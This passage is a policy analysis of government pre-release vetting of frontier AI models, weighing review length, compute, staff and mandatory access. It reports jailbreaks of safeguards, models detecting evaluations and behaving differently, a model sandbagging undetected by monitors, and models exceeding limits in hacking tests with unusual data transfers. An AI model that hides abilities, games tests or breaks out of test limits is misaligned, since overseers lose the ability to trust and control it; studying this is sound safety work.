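After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still requires, and how easy the technique is to obtain. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure, since weaker models gave the same results. UK AISI's universal jailbreaks would score high on the second.

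### What 30 days of testing can establish

The review period in Gottheimer's bill is long enough to find serious faults, since UK AISI often needed only hours to do so, but too short to show that none remain. If testers made 300 independent attempts to break a safeguard and all of them failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

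Real attempts are not independent, because both testers and attackers learn from their failures. A developer may also notice an attacker and close the account well before the hundredth attempt. But testers can try only a small sample of what a general-purpose model can do, so a clean result on hacking, for example, is little evidence of safety in biology.

Repairs also take up review time. If testers need three days to find a jailbreak and the developer needs four to block it, a 30-day review allows four rounds, with two days left to check the final version. If the developer keeps adjusting its safeguards until launch, the public may receive a version that no outsider has tested, as may have happened with GPT-5.5.

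### Staff and computing power

Developers can put far more effort into testing than governments can. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of A100 chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. To match this within 30 days, an agency would need about 970 A100 chips running continuously. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, this would cost $1.4 million, more than half of the $2.5 million per model in the earlier example of how CAISI might spend its budget.

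Skilled people are also scarce. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving staff from other teams, something few government agencies could do.

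Evaluators don't need to match a developer's effort, because a single successful attack is enough to reveal a weakness. UK AISI broke GPT-5.6's safeguards despite all of OpenAI's computing power. But OpenAI had given it the exact wording of its safety policies, the reasoning of the system that checks for dangerous answers, and immediate feedback on which requests that system flagged. Ordinary attackers have none of this, so a criminal would probably need longer than the six hours or so that UK AISI needs. The institute's success also depended on how much OpenAI was willing to share.

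Anthropic has promised to give government testers technical staff and a "significant" amount of computing power. This would make their tests more thorough, but the agency would depend on the company it was examining for part of its equipment.

The agencies with a public testing record may not do the vetting. Trump's June order divided the testing among several national security bodies, including the NSA, and did not give CAISI the central role, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Gottheimer's bill would also rely on the NSA, which has great expertise in hacking but has published little that outsiders could use to judge how well it tests AI models.

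### Models that recognise a test

A test is less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently because of it. Anthropic found that the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though this had only modest effects on its behaviour. For the model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic described the rates of test awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized". Researchers who look only at a model's written reasoning will therefore miss some cases.

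Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs that GPT-6 Astra recognised it was being tested in 41.1% of samples when set to reason at length, Forkast reports. Suppose a model took a dangerous action in 10% of ordinary cases but never when it recognised a test. If it recognised 41% of tests, evaluators would see the action in 5.9% of them and still know something was wrong, but they would never see it if the model recognised every test.

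Models might also hide an ability by performing badly on purpose. In adversarial tests, OpenAI found that Astra could do this without the company's monitoring systems detecting it. The researchers had mostly instructed the model to evade the monitors, so the result does not show that Astra would hide an ability without being told to.

Because of these problems, a government review is more trustworthy when it finds a danger than when it clears a model. A jailbreak that works is a real weakness whether or not the model recognised the test, and a model can't break into a practice network without having the skill. Good behaviour and low scores are much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

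### Accidents during government tests

The Hugging Face breach happened during a developer's own tests, but government tests have gone wrong too. On 25 July 2026 UK AISI began an evaluation in which models had to break into simulated networks. The institute had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and had left the models connected to the internet so they could download tools. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the limits of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another developer.

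UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute thinks the transfers may have happened partly because nobody had explicitly told the models how they could use the internet. A less experienced agency might have taken longer to notice.

The accidents also revealed a fault the tests were not designed to find. In its assessment of Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because incidents in hacking evaluations had made it less certain how its models would behave. Tests that go badly can still be useful if the testers report what happened.

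### Secret knowledge, later tests and inside access

Supporters of government testing say officials know things private testers cannot. The argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, where someone without access to secrets may be unable to tell whether an answer is dangerous. Anthropic has worked on nuclear safeguards with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American stockpile, and with the Energy Department's laboratories. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton says CAISI's national security expertise complements the company's own tests, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

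The public cases on hacking are clearer evidence of skilled and persistent testing than of the value of secret information. Classified findings may have mattered a great deal, but outsiders can't assess them.

Another way to deal with the shortage of time is to keep testing after release. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that long collaborations find more than single evaluations, and CAISI found the ChatGPT Agent flaws through such a collaboration. Daniel Ho of Stanford University says that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough", and wants developers to report harmful incidents as well. Testing after release does little for open-weight models, though, because nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

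Evaluators who work inside a company, as Amodei proposes, could learn how its systems work before a review begins. They could also examine models the company never plans to release, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face. This would extend an existing practice, since Anthropic was already in daily contact with government testers at critical times. The main risk is that evaluators who spend months beside a company's engineers become reluctant to criticise them.

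### Would compulsory tests bring better access?

Developers can withdraw from voluntary testing. In September 2026 Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's pre-release tests, although the institute had tested Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic had paused some outside hacking evaluations after an accident in the institute's tests, but eWeek could not establish why the company treated the two models differently.

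A law could prevent such gaps. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let the Energy Department demand a model's code, training data and weights. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says a developer that refused would be barred from releasing the model and fined at least $1 million a day. The ban would probably persuade a large company to comply, but the minimum fine alone might not, since a new model could bring in more than $10 million a day in revenue.

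The European Commission already has similar powers over the largest models. It can demand a model's source code, weights and access to the computers that run it, and can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Mills, 2026, *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*).

Companies are less likely to be candid with government testers if testing is mandatory. OpenAI and Anthropic helped testers most by meeting them often and providing custom versions of their systems, and Anthropic also by sharing a record of the weaknesses it already knew about. Help of this kind is hard to specify in a law. If such a record could delay a launch, the company's lawyers would have reason to keep it short, and engineers might avoid writing down their doubts. But a developer that expected a strict examination would have more reason to find and fix faults beforehand.

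The American voluntary system already partly has this drawback. Since the Fable order, companies have had reason to fear both refusing a test and revealing a fault. In November AP reported that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Mills. Developers may tell testers less if they expect technical findings to reach political officials outside any formal procedure.

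Government secrecy also makes the testing harder to trust. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety. CAISI still published its assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the instruction was either limited or temporary. If the results on American models stay secret, customers and independent researchers can't tell whether a review was thorough.

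Compulsory rules can encourage people to admit mistakes, as they do in aviation. American pilots can report safety mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. A vetting law could spare developers from fines for faults they disclose and repair promptly, and punish concealment heavily. The agency would still need the power to hold back a model until the developer repaired it. An honest developer could therefore lose some sales, but it would lose more if it hid the fault and was caught.
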